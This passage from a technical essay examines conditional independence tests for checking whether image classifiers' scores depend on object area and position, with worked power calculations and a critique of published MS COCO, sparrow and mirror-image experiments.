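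The median rule for σ also breaks down for a label coded as 0 or 1. If 10% of the pictures show a bus, 82% of all pairs have the same label, so the median distance is zero and the kernel would divide by zero. *Fourier Feature Methods for Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that the version of RCIT in the causal-learn library, a test closely related to RCoT, doesn't directly support discrete variables such as these labels, and proposes a replacement test for use with mixed data.

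### Nearest neighbours

CMIknn, introduced by Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, estimates conditional mutual information, the measure of shared information that is zero only under conditional independence. With H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, it is

I(X; S | Y) = H(X, Y) + H(S, Y) − H(Y) − H(X, S, Y).

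CMIknn estimates this quantity by counting neighbours. Around each picture i, it enlarges a box until it contains the k nearest pictures in terms of area, score and conditioning variable together. It then counts how many pictures fall within the same distance when it ignores the score (k_XY), the area (k_SY), or both (k_Y). The estimate is

ψ(k) + average over i of [ψ(k_Y) − ψ(k_XY) − ψ(k_SY)],

where ψ, the digamma function, is close to the logarithm for large numbers.

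Suppose that, among 1,000 bus photographs, 200 have an area similar to that of a given photograph and 200 have a similar score. If area and score were independent, about 200 × 200 / 1,000 = 40 photographs would be similar in both. If the actual number is 100, the given photograph contributes roughly log(100/40), or 0.92. The estimate is the average of these contributions over all photographs.

To build the null distribution, CMIknn gives each picture the X value of one of its nearest neighbours in the conditioning variable. Runge found that choosing among five to ten neighbours works well. With too many, the test swaps values between pictures that aren't comparable and raises false alarms, while using only one to three reduces power. For the information estimate, Runge recommends a k of 10% to 20% of the sample. A larger k makes the estimate steadier but blurs fine detail, so the test can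 miss a score that rises and falls several times over a short range of positions.

Runge designed the test for continuous data. Before counting neighbours, it adds a little noise to break ties and replaces all values with their ranks. If the test were applied directly to a label, 1,000 bus pictures would get 1,000 different ranks in random order, and the test would treat the differences between those ranks as real. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists newer versions for mixtures of continuous and categorical data. One of them is in Tigramite, the software package that contains CMIknn.

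### Prediction with decision trees

If area carries information about the score beyond the label, knowing the area should improve predictions of the score. *Fast Conditional Independence Test for Vector Variables with Large Sample Sizes* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2018) introduces a test based on this idea, called FCIT. It sets aside a tenth of the pictures and trains two decision trees on the rest, one that predicts the score from label and area and one that uses only the label. A decision tree makes predictions by repeatedly splitting the data, for instance into objects above and below a certain size. FCIT compares the trees' mean squared errors on the pictures it set aside. It does this for eight random divisions of the pictures and applies a t-test to the differences in error. The test works with labels because a tree can split on them like on any other variable.

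FCIT assumes that dependence always reduces the mean squared error of prediction, which Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true. The mean is the prediction that minimizes squared error, so FCIT can't detect an effect that changes only the spread of the scores. In the earlier example of cancelling effects, large and small buses had the same mean score, so knowing the size doesn't improve the prediction of the score. But no large bus had the same score as a small one, so the score determines the size exactly, and the test would detect the dependence if it predicted size from score instead. Its result therefore depends on which variable the researcher chooses to predict.

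The t-test is also questionable because it treats the eight differences as independent even though the splits reuse the same pictures. Users can adjust the number of splits, the share of pictures set aside and the size of the trees.

Someone who cares only about average scores may not mind missing a change in spread. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks*, develop a test of the narrower question of whether E(S | X, Y) equals E(S | Y). They note that rejecting mean independence directly means that the feature improves predictions of the average, whereas rejecting full conditional independence has no such direct interpretation.

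### No test works for every continuous distribution

Shah and Peters prove a limit on all conditional independence tests when the conditioning variable is continuous. If a test's false alarm rate is at most α for every continuous distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, then its power, the probability that it detects real dependence, is also at most α for any dependence and any sample size.

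The proof starts with any data in which X and S are dependent given Z. It truncates X to a finite number of digits and appends those digits to Z, far after the decimal point. The new data are almost identical to the old, but the new Z determines X, so X adds no information about S and the two are independent given Z. A test that rejects independence for the original data will usually also reject it for the new data, where the rejection is a false alarm.

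He and colleagues give an example in which two quantities are each the sum of independent noise and the thirtieth decimal digit of Z. The quantities are independent given Z, but anyone who doesn't know which digit to look at will find a strong dependence that Z doesn't seem to explain.

The theorem does not prevent a researcher from testing whether a bus's score depends on its area given only the label, because a label with few values has no distant digits in which information could be hidden. Shah and Peters point out that when the conditioning variable takes only the values 1 and 2, a researcher can test each group separately and combine the results. Within each group, the test is an ordinary independence test, and shuffling controls the false alarm rate exactly.

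The difficulty returns when we also condition on camera distance to remove it as a confounder. Almost every photograph has a different distance, so there are no groups of photographs at the same distance to shuffle within. We can group similar distances instead, but this helps only if the groups are narrow. A bus 10 metres away covers about four times as much of the image as the same bus at 20 metres, so a group that spans this range still contains much of the confounding. Narrower groups contain less of it, but they also have fewer pictures to shuffle.

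Regression is an alternative to grouping. Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure, which predicts area and score from the conditioning variables, multiplies the two residuals for each picture to get R, and computes

T = √n × mean(R) / standard deviation(R).

Under conditional independence, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution if the predictions are accurate enough that the product of their two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. The method requires a regression suited to the data, but no assumption about the whole joint distribution. Because it averages over the conditioning variables, it also misses effects that cancel out.

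Small regression errors can cause many false alarms. Suppose area varies by 10 percentage points and score by 0.1 around their true averages at each distance. Suppose also that the fitted curves are off by 2 points and 0.02, and that both errors have the same sign at every distance. The mean of R is then 0.04 instead of zero, and its standard deviation is about 1. With 400 pictures, T averages 0.8, and a test at the 0.05 level raises a false alarm about 13% of the time. With 10,000 pictures, T averages 4, and the false alarm rate rises to 98%. More pictures help only if they also reduce the regression errors fast enough.

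He and colleagues show that the same mechanism causes false alarms in kernel tests. Errors in the two regressions tend to be smooth functions of the same variables, so they vary together and look like dependence. In one simulation, the false alarm rate was 21% when the test checked for dependence involving the same variables as the regressions, and 10% when it checked for dependence involving different ones.

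Choosing the width of the kernel for the conditioning variable creates a further conflict between detecting real dependence and avoiding false alarms. He and colleagues simulate a dependence that alternates between positive and negative as the conditioning variable changes, as if moving a bus to the right raised its score at some distances and lowered it at others. The generalised covariance measure can't detect this, but a kernel test can if the width matches the scale of the alternation. They choose the width that maximises estimated power. With 200 training samples, however, some widths sharply increased the false alarm rate, and this procedure tends to select them because spurious dependence from regression errors also raises the estimated power. With 1,000 training samples, false alarms remained under control. They stress that splitting the data into training and test sets isn't enough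 to solve the problem.

### Majority voting

Every test has weaknesses, so both studies of skin-lesion classifiers run three tests and report the majority decision. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues use partial correlation, FCIT and HSIC. Penzel and colleagues use conditional HSIC, RCoT and CMIknn.

If three tests each have a false alarm rate of α and err independently, their majority vote gives a false alarm with probability 3α² − 2α³, which is 0.03% for α = 1%. But tests on the same pictures tend to make the same errors. If all three always agree, the rate stays at 1%. In the worst case it rises to 1.5%, because the three tests produce 0.03 false alarms on average and a wrong majority requires at least two.

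The effect of majority voting on power also depends on how powerful the individual tests are. If three independent tests each have 90% power, the majority vote has 97%, but if each has 30%, the vote has only 22%. Voting loses the most power when only one test can detect the dependence. For example, if HSIC always detects a certain change in spread and the other two tests reject only by chance, 1% of the time each, the majority detects the change about 2% of the time. Disagreement between tests, which is common on skin images, may therefore indicate what kind of dependence exists, and a majority vote discards this information.

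Penzel and colleagues justify voting partly with the theorem of Shah and Peters. But the theorem doesn't apply to a label such as "melanoma or not", which has only two values, and shuffling within labels already controls false alarms. A better reason to use several tests is that nobody knows in advance what form the dependence takes. A researcher could therefore reject independence if any of the three p-values is below 0.01/3. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 1% and still catches effects that only one test can detect, although each test has to meet a stricter threshold.

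### Tests for whole images

The tests described so far need a feature that someone can measure, such as area. Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2026) extend them to whole pictures in *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*. They use a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and apply a test such as RCoT, CMIknn or FCIT to the embedding. They prove that if the test on the embeddings controls false alarms, so does the combined procedure, as long as the network didn't learn from the values of the other variable in the test sample. A network trained on separate data meets this condition, but one trained to predict that variable from the same pictures generally doesn't, because it can pick up chance patterns.

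Such a test could be useful for studying an object's surroundings, which a single number cannot describe. A researcher might erase the bus from each picture, compute an embedding of the rest and test whether the embedding is related to the bus's score given the label. But the hole would still indicate the size of the bus. Separating the effect of the surroundings from that of size would require conditioning on area, a continuous variable, which would bring back the problem of regression errors.

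Simnacher and colleagues compared the tests on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They used real scans and confounders, such as age and head size, but simulated the trait to be tested so that they knew the right answer. They ran each setting 200 times at a significance level of 0.05, with 145 to 10,000 scans. The table gives their main results and, for comparison, those of a Wald test, which adjusts for confounders only linearly.

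| Test | False alarms | Power | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCoT | too many up to about 1,100 scans, at most slightly too many above | among the highest | short for all sample sizes |
| CMIknn | under control | similar to RCoT with one embedding, almost none with another | about 37 minutes for 1,100 scans |
| FCIT | under control, often near zero | low | fairly long |
| Wald test | too many above about 1,500 scans when confounding was nonlinear | among the highest | independent of sample size |

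FCIT raised too few false alarms rather than too many, despite its questionable t-test. The ranking may not hold for object size, because these tests had to handle embeddings of more than 100 numbers and several confounders, most of them continuous, whereas a size test has one feature and usually conditions only on a label. RCoT's false alarms in small samples come partly from its approximate null distribution, which a researcher can replace with shuffling within labels. A more general problem is that power depends on the embedding. CMIknn detected almost nothing when the embedding had little in common with the features used to simulate the trait, so a negative result may mean only that the embedding left out the relevant property.

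## Size and position tests on MS COCO photographs

Reimers and colleagues used RCoT to test whether the scores of two classifiers depend on the size and position of objects in everyday photographs. The scores depended on object area for most of the 80 classes and on vertical position for more than half, but rarely on left-right position. The results are good evidence that such dependence is common, but much weaker evidence that area is irrelevant for particular classes or that one classifier is better than the other.

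### Classifiers, pictures and features

The two classifiers are ML-GCN (Chen and colleagues, 2019) and SRN, the Spatial Regularization Network (Zhu and colleagues, 2017). Both are multi-label classifiers that use the tendency of some labels to occur together. ML-GCN uses a graph that links labels according to how often they co-occur in the training pictures. SRN computes a map for each label showing where the evidence for it lies, and learns how these maps relate to one another.

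The ML-GCN weights came from Chen and colleagues. For SRN, Reimers mentions only published code, so the group may have trained the tested network itself.

The pictures are the 40,504 validation photographs from the 2014 MS COCO release, which are separate from its 82,783 training photographs. Lin and colleagues grouped pictures by photographer and date before dividing them, which helps keep shots of the same scene from appearing in both sets. The validation set can therefore contain several shots that one photographer took on the same day. RCoT treats every picture as independent, so the effective sample may be somewhat smaller than the number of pictures.

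For each of the 80 classes, Reimers and colleagues tested whether the score depended on each of six features. They used a significance level of 0.001 because there are so many classes. They expected the score to depend on area, since big objects should be easier to detect, but not on position. The table gives the number of classes for which they detected a dependence.

| Feature | Definition | ML-GCN | SRN |
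|---|---|---|---|
| Area | share of the picture that the object covers | 73 | 69 |
| Horizontal half | left or right half of the picture | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal position | horizontal coordinate of the centre of mass | 10 | 16 |
| Vertical half | top or bottom half of the picture | 25 | 32 |
| Vertical position | vertical coordinate of the centre of mass | 51 | 54 |
| Angle | direction from the picture's centre to the centre of mass | 24 | 31 |

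If no feature mattered, these 960 tests would produce about one detection by chance at the nominal false alarm rate. They produced 387. RCoT can give too many false alarms in samples of about a thousand or fewer, as Simnacher and colleagues found on brain scans, but the false alarm rate would have to be several hundred times the nominal one to explain the area results.

### Interpreting the position results

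The two horizontal counts are low, as expected after training on mirrored pictures. The only class in the "horizontal half" row is "mouse" for both classifiers.

ML-GCN's score depends on vertical position for 51 classes, but on whether the object is in the top or bottom half of the picture for only 25. The gap may arise because recording only the half discards information about position. If position follows a normal distribution, replacing it with "top" or "bottom" reduces its correlation with the score by about a fifth, for example from 0.1 to 0.08. In a class with 1,267 pictures, the average in this set, a standard correlation test at the 0.001 level detects a correlation of 0.1 in 61% of cases, but one of 0.08 in only 33%. A score that peaks at mid-height and falls equally towards the top and bottom would also depend on position but not on half.

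The angle is an awkward feature. If it is a plain number of degrees, it jumps from 360 to 0 between two nearly identical directions. For an object near the centre, a shift of a few pixels can change the angle completely. It also ignores how far the object is from the centre, and none of the other positional features measures that distance directly. A direct measure would be useful because a drop in score towards the edges is an obvious effect to look for, and Chew and colleagues found one in CLIP.

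Vertical position is also correlated with area. In a photograph taken from eye level, a sheep near the bottom edge is usually closer to the camera than one halfway up, so it appears larger. If area has a correlation of 0.4 with the score and 0.3 with vertical position, then vertical position has a correlation of 0.12 with the score even if the classifier doesn't use it. With 1,267 pictures, a correlation test detects this 84% of the time. Reimers and colleagues conclude that ML-GCN doesn't recognise objects independently of their position. That may well be true, but to show it with the vertical results, they would also have to condition on area.

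### Seven classes with no detected effect of area

For ML-GCN, the test found no dependence on area for "sheep", "elephant", "bear", "giraffe", "kite", "toaster" and "hairdryer". Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to recognise toasters and hairdryers by their context, because each appears in fewer than 75 pictures. They also suggest that it may recognise the four animals by a part of the body, such as the eyes.

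There is some evidence that classifiers use context for the two rare classes, toaster and hairdryer. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, trained a multi-label classifier on MS COCO pictures and compared each class's average score with and without another item in view. The "toaster" score for pictures of toasters was 3.7 times as high with a ceiling in view, and the "hairdryer" score for pictures of hairdryers was 4.0 times as high with a towel in view. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the experiment and found ratios of 2.0 and 3.5. They computed these ratios on a fifth of the training set, and the full set contains only 151 pictures of toasters and 128 of hairdryers, so the ratios are imprecise.

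But a classifier that relies on context can still depend on area. Toasters and hairdryers are among the 20 classes that Singh and colleagues found to depend most on context, and ML-GCN's score does depend on area for the other 18. For one of these, "baseball glove", the average score was 339 times as high with a person in the picture as without one (31 times in the replication). These ratios come from a different network than ML-GCN, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if reliance on context explained the missing effect of area for toasters and hairdryers, the effect should probably be missing for baseball gloves too. A more obvious difference from the other 18 classes is that toasters and hairdryers are very rare.

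### How many pictures the test needs

Kim and colleagues counted the pictures containing each of these 20 classes in the same validation set. Toasters appear in 74 pictures and hairdryers in 69. The next rarest class, "apple", appears in 452, and the most common, "car", in 4,173.

These counts make it possible to calculate how likely a test is to detect a given correlation. For a standard two-sided correlation test with n pictures and a true correlation r, the test statistic is approximately normal with mean

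√(n − 3) × artanh(r)

and standard deviation 1. At the 0.001 level it has to exceed 3.29. For toasters and a correlation of 0.2, the mean is √71 × 0.203 = 1.71. This is 1.58 below the threshold, so the statistic exceeds the threshold only about 6% of the time.

| Class | Pictures | Power for r = 0.1 | Power for r = 0.2 | Power for r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hairdryer | 69 | 1% | 5% | 22% |
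| toaster | 74 | 1% | 6% | 25% |
| apple | 452 | 12% | 84% | over 99% |
| average class | 1,267 | 61% | over 99% | over 99% |
| car | 4,173 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

If area and score had a correlation of 0.2 for both toasters and hairdryers, the test would miss both about 90% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the correlation would have to be about 0.45 for toasters, compared with 0.12 for the average class and 0.06 for cars. RCoT probably has even less power to detect a linear relation than these figures imply, because it also tests for many other kinds of dependence. Low power could therefore explain the negative results for the two rare classes. The network may rely on context to recognize these objects, but the test provides no evidence that it does.

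The average of 1,267 pictures per class is also a little misleading, because a few very common classes raise it. Of the 20 classes that Kim and colleagues counted, 13 appear in fewer pictures than the average.

The other five negative results are more informative if those classes aren't also rare. With 500 pictures, for example, the test would detect a correlation of 0.2 in 89% of cases, but a correlation of 0.1 in only 15%. A negative result would then be fair evidence against a moderate linear effect of area, but not against a weak one.

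The explanation in terms of eyes isn't convincing. Area matters for the other six of MS COCO's ten animal classes, including cows, horses and zebras. Eyes also appear larger when the animal does, so a network that relies on eyes should detect them more easily on a large sheep than on a small one.

Chance seems unlikely to explain this pattern, though. If the five classes were drawn at random from the 78 that remain without toasters and hairdryers, at least four would be animals only 0.07% of the time. This figure deserves some scepticism, because the pattern was noticeable only after the results were in. Elephants and giraffes may be so distinctive that their scores are close to 1 at almost every size at which people photograph them, which would leave little variation for area to explain. Plots of score against area for these classes would help to check this.

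### Pictures without the object

The average class is absent from 97% of the validation pictures, so its area there is zero and its position is undefined. Reimers and colleagues don't say in their description of the experiment whether they left these pictures out, and neither does Reimers in the later thesis.

If those pictures were left out, all the remaining ones have the same label for the class. The test is then an ordinary independence test, with the sample sizes in the table above.

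Including the 40,430 pictures without a toaster shouldn't make the test more powerful. Their toaster area and label mean are both zero, so they contribute nothing to the covariance between area and score, and the effective sample is still the 74 pictures with a toaster.

Keeping them, however, would make the median rule for the kernel width fail, as it does for a yes-or-no label, because about 94% of all pairs of pictures for the average class would have the same area, zero. The position test would need an arbitrary value in place of the missing coordinates.

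It is also unclear whether they conditioned on the yes-or-no label for the class under test or on the full list of 80 labels. The choice affects what a detection means. Of the 2,963 validation pictures with a cup, for example, 1,449 also show a dining table, and Singh and colleagues found that the average "cup" score was 1.8 times as high with a dining table as without one. If cups on dining tables also tend to cover a smaller or larger share of the picture than other cups, area and score will still be dependent after conditioning on "cup" alone, whether or not the classifier uses the size of the cup.

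Conditioning on all 80 labels would account for whether a dining table is present, but everyday scenes contain far more label combinations than RCoT's 25 conditioning features can represent.

### Is ML-GCN better than SRN?

Reimers and colleagues prefer ML-GCN to SRN partly because area is relevant to ML-GCN for more classes. They take this as a sign that ML-GCN may be better at identifying the object itself, while SRN may rely more on context. They also prefer ML-GCN because position is relevant to it for fewer classes, and they want an object detector to be independent of position.

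The first reason is weak because a classifier's scores can depend on an object's area even if the classifier doesn't use the object itself. Of the 1,190 validation pictures with a tennis racket, 1,180 also contain a person. A network that recognises rackets only by the player would probably still give scores that vary with the racket's area, because both appear larger when the camera is closer. A network that recognises toasters by the surrounding kitchen might give a lower score when the toaster fills the frame and hides the kitchen. In both cases the test would correctly find a dependence on area, even though the network does not identify the object.

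*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that measures of multi-label accuracy show which classes a model predicts, but not whether the prediction comes from the object or its context. A test that uses the same image-level scores can't easily separate the two either. It would also be surprising if ML-GCN were the network that relied less on context, because its graph of co-occurring labels is designed to exploit context. Whether dependence on area is desirable depends on its cause.

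In the second reason, the number of significant results serves as a measure of how strongly a classifier depends on position. Suppose each of the 80 classes had 1,267 pictures. If the correlation between position and score were 0.10 in every class for one classifier and 0.13 for another, we would expect about 49 detections for the first and 73 for the second. Yet position would explain 1% of the variance in the first classifier's scores and 1.7% in the second's. With correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, both classifiers would have 80 detections, although position would explain 9% of the variance for one and 36% for the other.

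Reimers and colleagues don't report a test of whether the two classifiers differ. McNemar's test would be a natural choice. It uses only the classes for which one classifier shows a dependence and the other doesn't, and tests whether the split between the classifiers is more uneven than coin tosses would produce. The number of such classes can't be worked out from the totals, but the p-value is lowest if all the disagreements are in the same direction. For area, this would mean four classes in which only ML-GCN shows a dependence, so the lowest possible p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The last column of the table gives the p-value if two classes disagree in the opposite direction.

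| Feature | Difference in classes | Lowest possible p-value | p-value with two opposite classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 4 | 0.125 | 0.289 |
| Horizontal position | 6 | 0.031 | 0.109 |
| Vertical half | 7 | 0.016 | 0.065 |
| Vertical position | 3 | 0.250 | 0.453 |
| Angle | 7 | 0.016 | 0.065 |

The difference for area can't be significant at the 0.05 level, whatever the results for individual classes. The differences for horizontal position, vertical half and angle could be significant, but only if nearly all disagreements go in the same direction. SRN has the higher count for four of the five positional features and the same count for the fifth. This is weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would provide, because the features overlap. A classifier that depends more strongly on vertical position will also tend to have more detections for vertical half and angle.

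A better comparison would estimate how strong the dependence is for each class and classifier on the same pictures, for example as a correlation. Repeatedly resampling these pictures would show how uncertain the difference between classifiers is. Training each network several times would also help, because training involves chance and another copy of SRN might have a different number of detections.

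No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests on classifiers from 2025 or 2026. The project page of Reimers and the Jena computer vision group lists later work, up to 2024, on subjects including skin lesions, cauliflower harvests and facial expressions, but no new test on MS COCO. Multi-label classifiers have changed considerably since the original tests. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) names ADDS, which matches visual features with text, as one of the best-performing methods. The counts for ML-GCN and SRN may not apply to such networks.

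### Two species of sparrow

Reimers and colleagues also tested a bird classifier, and every result for it was negative. The classifier is an Inception-V3 network that Cui and colleagues had trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs, and then on CUB200, a collection of bird photographs. Reimers and colleagues adapted it to distinguish only white-crowned from white-throated sparrows. According to a bird guide, the two main differences between the species are yellow lores (the patches between eye and bill) and white markings on the throat.

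For each marking, they measured the share of the picture it covers and its average hue. They then ran RCoT on all 120 pictures of the two species, at a significance level of 0.05.

| Marking | p-value for area | p-value for colour |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow lores | 0.406 | 0.446 |
| White throat markings | 0.404 | 0.330 |

The paper concludes that neither the size nor the colour of the markings is relevant to the classifier. It describes this result as unsurprising, because neural networks often use complex features that differ from the ones human experts use.

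But 120 pictures are few for such a conclusion. With this sample, a standard correlation test detects a correlation of 0.2 about 59% of the time. The useful sample is probably smaller, since white-crowned sparrows lack these markings. In their pictures, the area of the markings is zero and the hue is undefined, just as for an absent toaster. If half the pictures show white-throated sparrows, only about 60 are informative, and the power falls to 33%. Four independent tests with this power would all miss such a correlation about one time in five. The results count against strong linear effects, since the test would detect a correlation of 0.35 about 80% of the time even with 60 pictures.

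The sample probably also includes some of the network's training pictures, because Cui and colleagues trained it on CUB200 and the test used every picture of the two species. A network's scores on its training pictures are often nearly perfect, which leaves little variation for any feature to explain.

Another problem would remain even with more pictures. The markings are useful to a classifier because only one of the two species has them, and conditioning on the species removes this difference. The test can then detect only whether white-throated sparrows with larger or yellower patches get different scores from other white-throated sparrows. Suppose the network's score depends only on whether a white throat patch is present, and the patch is visible in every picture of a white-throated sparrow. The score would be the same for large and small patches, so the test would find no dependence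 on the patch's area, even though the network's decision depends entirely on the patch.

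## Mirror images as a baseline

Because Chen and colleagues randomly flipped ML-GCN's training pictures horizontally, the network's score should depend very little on whether an object is on the left or right. This makes the object's side a negative control, a feature that should not matter and so can show how often the method gives false alarms.

For each classifier, Reimers and colleagues detected a dependence on the left-right half for one of the 80 classes. If the 80 tests are independent, this result is compatible with any false alarm rate up to about 6%, at 95% confidence, so it can't confirm the nominal rate of 0.1%. If false alarms are about equally common for all the features tested, the baseline does rule out a rate high enough to explain the 25 classes for which ML-GCN's score depends on the vertical half, or the 73 for which it depends on area. That assumption is safer for the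 vertical half, which has two values like the left-right half, than for area, which is continuous.

### When the half test should find nothing

Let I be a random picture with label Y, and M(I) its mirror image. S(I) is the score and H(I) is the half that contains the object's centre of mass. The test should find nothing if two conditions hold:

1. The classifier gives every picture and its mirror image the same score: S(M(I)) = S(I).
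2. Among pictures with the same label, every picture is as likely as its mirror image.

To prove this, take any set A of scores. By condition 2, we can replace I with M(I) without changing any probability:

P(S(I) ∈ A, H(I) = left | Y) = P(S(M(I)) ∈ A, H(M(I)) = left | Y).

By condition 1, S(M(I)) equals S(I). The mirror image has its object on the left exactly when the original has it on the right. The right-hand side is therefore

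P(S(I) ∈ A, H(I) = right | Y).

If A contains all possible scores, this shows that left and right each have probability 1/2 (leaving aside objects centred exactly on the midline). Dividing both sides by 1/2 gives

P(S ∈ A | left, Y) = P(S ∈ A | right, Y),

so score and half are independent given the label.

A real dependence on the half therefore means that at least one condition fails. Random flips in training address only condition 1. They don't change the validation photographs, so condition 2 depends entirely on the world and on photographers' habits.

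### Distance from the midline

The proof is compatible with a score that depends on horizontal position. A score that falls equally towards both edges, such as the earlier 0.9 − 0.4x² with x measured from the midline, satisfies condition 1. The half test can't detect this dependence, but a test of horizontal position can if it is sensitive to curved relations, as RCoT is.

This could explain why horizontal position matters for more classes than which half of the picture the object is in. A network that responds only to size would still give scores that vary with distance from the midline, because size limits where an object can be. If a bus takes up 80% of the picture's width and is fully in view, the centre of its bounding box lies within 10% of the width from the midline. Smaller buses can be farther from it.

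A left-right difference may also exist for these classes but be too weak for the less informative half test to detect. To distinguish between the two explanations, one could first test |x|, the distance from the midline, and then test the half among objects with similar |x|. The proof also covers the second test, because mirroring changes neither |x| nor the object's area. Under the two conditions, the score is therefore independent of the half even among objects of the same size at the same distance from the midline.

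### The computer mouse

Reimers offers no explanation for why the half matters to both classifiers for the class "mouse", meaning a computer mouse.

This result could be due to chance. Eighty independent tests at the 0.001 level produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or 7.7%. RCoT's true false alarm rate may be higher in small samples, and if it were 0.5%, the probability would be 33%. The tests flag the same class for both classifiers, but this is weaker evidence against chance than it would be if the two sets of tests were independent. Two independent sets would raise a false alarm for the same class only about 0.008% of the time. These two sets use the same photographs, so if the mice on the left happen to be harder to recognise in this sample, both classifiers will probably give them lower scores.

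The left-right difference could also reflect a real asymmetry in the pictures. Most people are right-handed and keep the mouse to the right of the keyboard. A photograph with the mouse on the left may show a left-hander's desk, a desk seen from the far side, or a mouse whose keyboard is out of view. If a visible keyboard raises the "mouse" score, which is plausible for networks that exploit labels occurring together, mice on the right will score higher even if the network treats left and right identically. This is only a hypothesis, but MS COCO has labels for both objects, so an easy first check would be to count how often a keyboard is visible when the mouse is on each side.

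Finally, the networks themselves might be biased toward one side. That seems less likely to me than the other two explanations, because a general bias should show up in more than one class.

### Testing pictures and network separately

A researcher can separate the two sources of asymmetry by scoring each photograph twice, once as it is and once mirrored. Let g be the average of the two scores, and let D be the score of the version with the object on the right minus the score of the version with the object on the left. A photograph with the object on the right then has the score g + D/2, and one with the object on the left has g − D/2. The difference between the mean scores of the two sides is therefore the sum of two terms:

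- **pictures:** mean(g | right) − mean(g | left)
- **network:** [mean(D | right) + mean(D | left)] / 2

The average g is the same for a picture and its mirror image, whatever the classifier does, so g always satisfies condition 1. If g depends on which half of the picture contains the object, the pictures with objects on the left must differ from those with objects on the right by more than reflection. The network term can be nonzero only if the classifier scores some pictures differently from their mirror images.

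This example uses two invented sets of 200 photographs, all showing a computer mouse. In the first set, a network gives a score of 0.9 if a keyboard is visible and 0.6 otherwise, regardless of which side the mouse is on. In the second, another network follows the same rule but adds 0.05 when the mouse is on the right.

| | Lopsided pictures, invariant network | Symmetric pictures, lopsided network |
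|---|---|---|
| Mice on the right / left | 150 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
| Keyboard visible, right / left | 80% / 40% | 60% / 60% |
| Mean score, right / left | 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
| p-value for the difference in means | below 0.000001 | about 0.02 |
| Difference D | 0 for every picture | 0.05 for every picture |

The invariant network clearly fails the half test, although mirroring an image never changes its score. The lopsided network passes at the 0.001 level, because variation between keyboards hides the small effect of the side. The paired differences give the right answer for both networks. They are also much more sensitive, because an image and its mirror image contain the same keyboard, so the keyboard's effect cancels. With real scores, D would vary from picture to picture, and a paired t-test or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test could check whether it is zero on average.

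The network term gives both sides equal weight, which matters if mirroring a picture changes the classifier's score regardless of the object's position. Suppose backward writing on the mouse pad lowers every mirrored picture's score by 0.04. Then D is 0.04 for mice photographed on the right and −0.04 for mice photographed on the left. With 150 mice on the right and 50 on the left, a plain average gives 0.02, which looks like a preference for the right, while equal weighting gives zero.

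An average of zero doesn't establish invariance either. If the network favours the right by 0.1 in half the pictures and the left by 0.1 in the other half, the mean of D is zero but the mean of its absolute value is 0.1, so researchers should report both means.

The absolute differences also depend on how difficult the pictures are. In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) compared a classifier's outputs for a picture with its outputs for altered copies, including a horizontal flip. They expected the outputs to be less stable when the classifier was wrong, and used this to build a detector of classification errors. A class with many errors may therefore have large absolute differences even if the classifier is not especially sensitive to left and right for that class.

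### Photographs are not mirror-symmetric

Condition 2 is false for many photographs. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Chirality*, call a collection of pictures visually chiral to the extent that a picture and its mirror image aren't equally likely to appear in it. They measured this by training a network to tell original photographs from mirrored ones. If the collection were symmetric, no network could exceed 50% accuracy on new pictures.

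They trained on photographs of people from Instagram and also tested the networks, without further training, on more varied photographs from Flickr.

| Training and test pictures | Accuracy on Instagram | Accuracy on Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| Resized | 92% | 57% |
| Randomly cropped | 80% | 59% |
| Randomly cropped, trained without visible text | 74% | 55% |

The 92% is misleading because the network partly relied on traces of JPEG compression near the corners, not just on what the photographs show. Random cropping made these traces harder to use. Text was the strongest remaining cue. Without it, the network used watches, which people usually wear on the left wrist; shirt collars, which usually button on a consistent side; and phones, which people hold in a particular way to photograph themselves in a mirror.

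Faces are asymmetric too. A network trained on a collection of portraits could tell whether a portrait had been mirrored with 81% accuracy, and with 60% accuracy on a separate collection. In the first collection, about twice as many people parted their hair from left to right as the other way, and more than two thirds looked towards the left.

Lin, Sun and colleagues distinguish this kind of asymmetry from asymmetry in the objects themselves. A hand differs from its mirror image, but left and right hands are about equally common, so photographs of hands can be symmetric as a collection. Conversely, an object with a plane of symmetry can be visually chiral if people photograph it from only one side. By the same reasoning, photographs of a symmetric computer mouse can be asymmetric as a collection because of where the mouse lies on the desk.

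Digital cameras reconstruct full colour from a sensor that records one colour per pixel, and then usually compress the picture. Lin, Sun and colleagues show that these two steps together can also leave a trace that distinguishes original from mirrored pictures, even when the pictures contain only random noise and the network sees random crops. So condition 2 probably never holds exactly for ordinary photographs.

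The half test is still useful, because an asymmetry affects it only if it is related to both the object's side and its score. Shirt buttons are unlikely to affect the "toaster" score, and the single detection per classifier in MS COCO suggests that most asymmetries have little effect at these sample sizes. Asymmetries are a greater concern for objects that people hold, wear or arrange with a preferred hand, and for objects that often appear next to text.

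### How close trained networks come to mirror invariance

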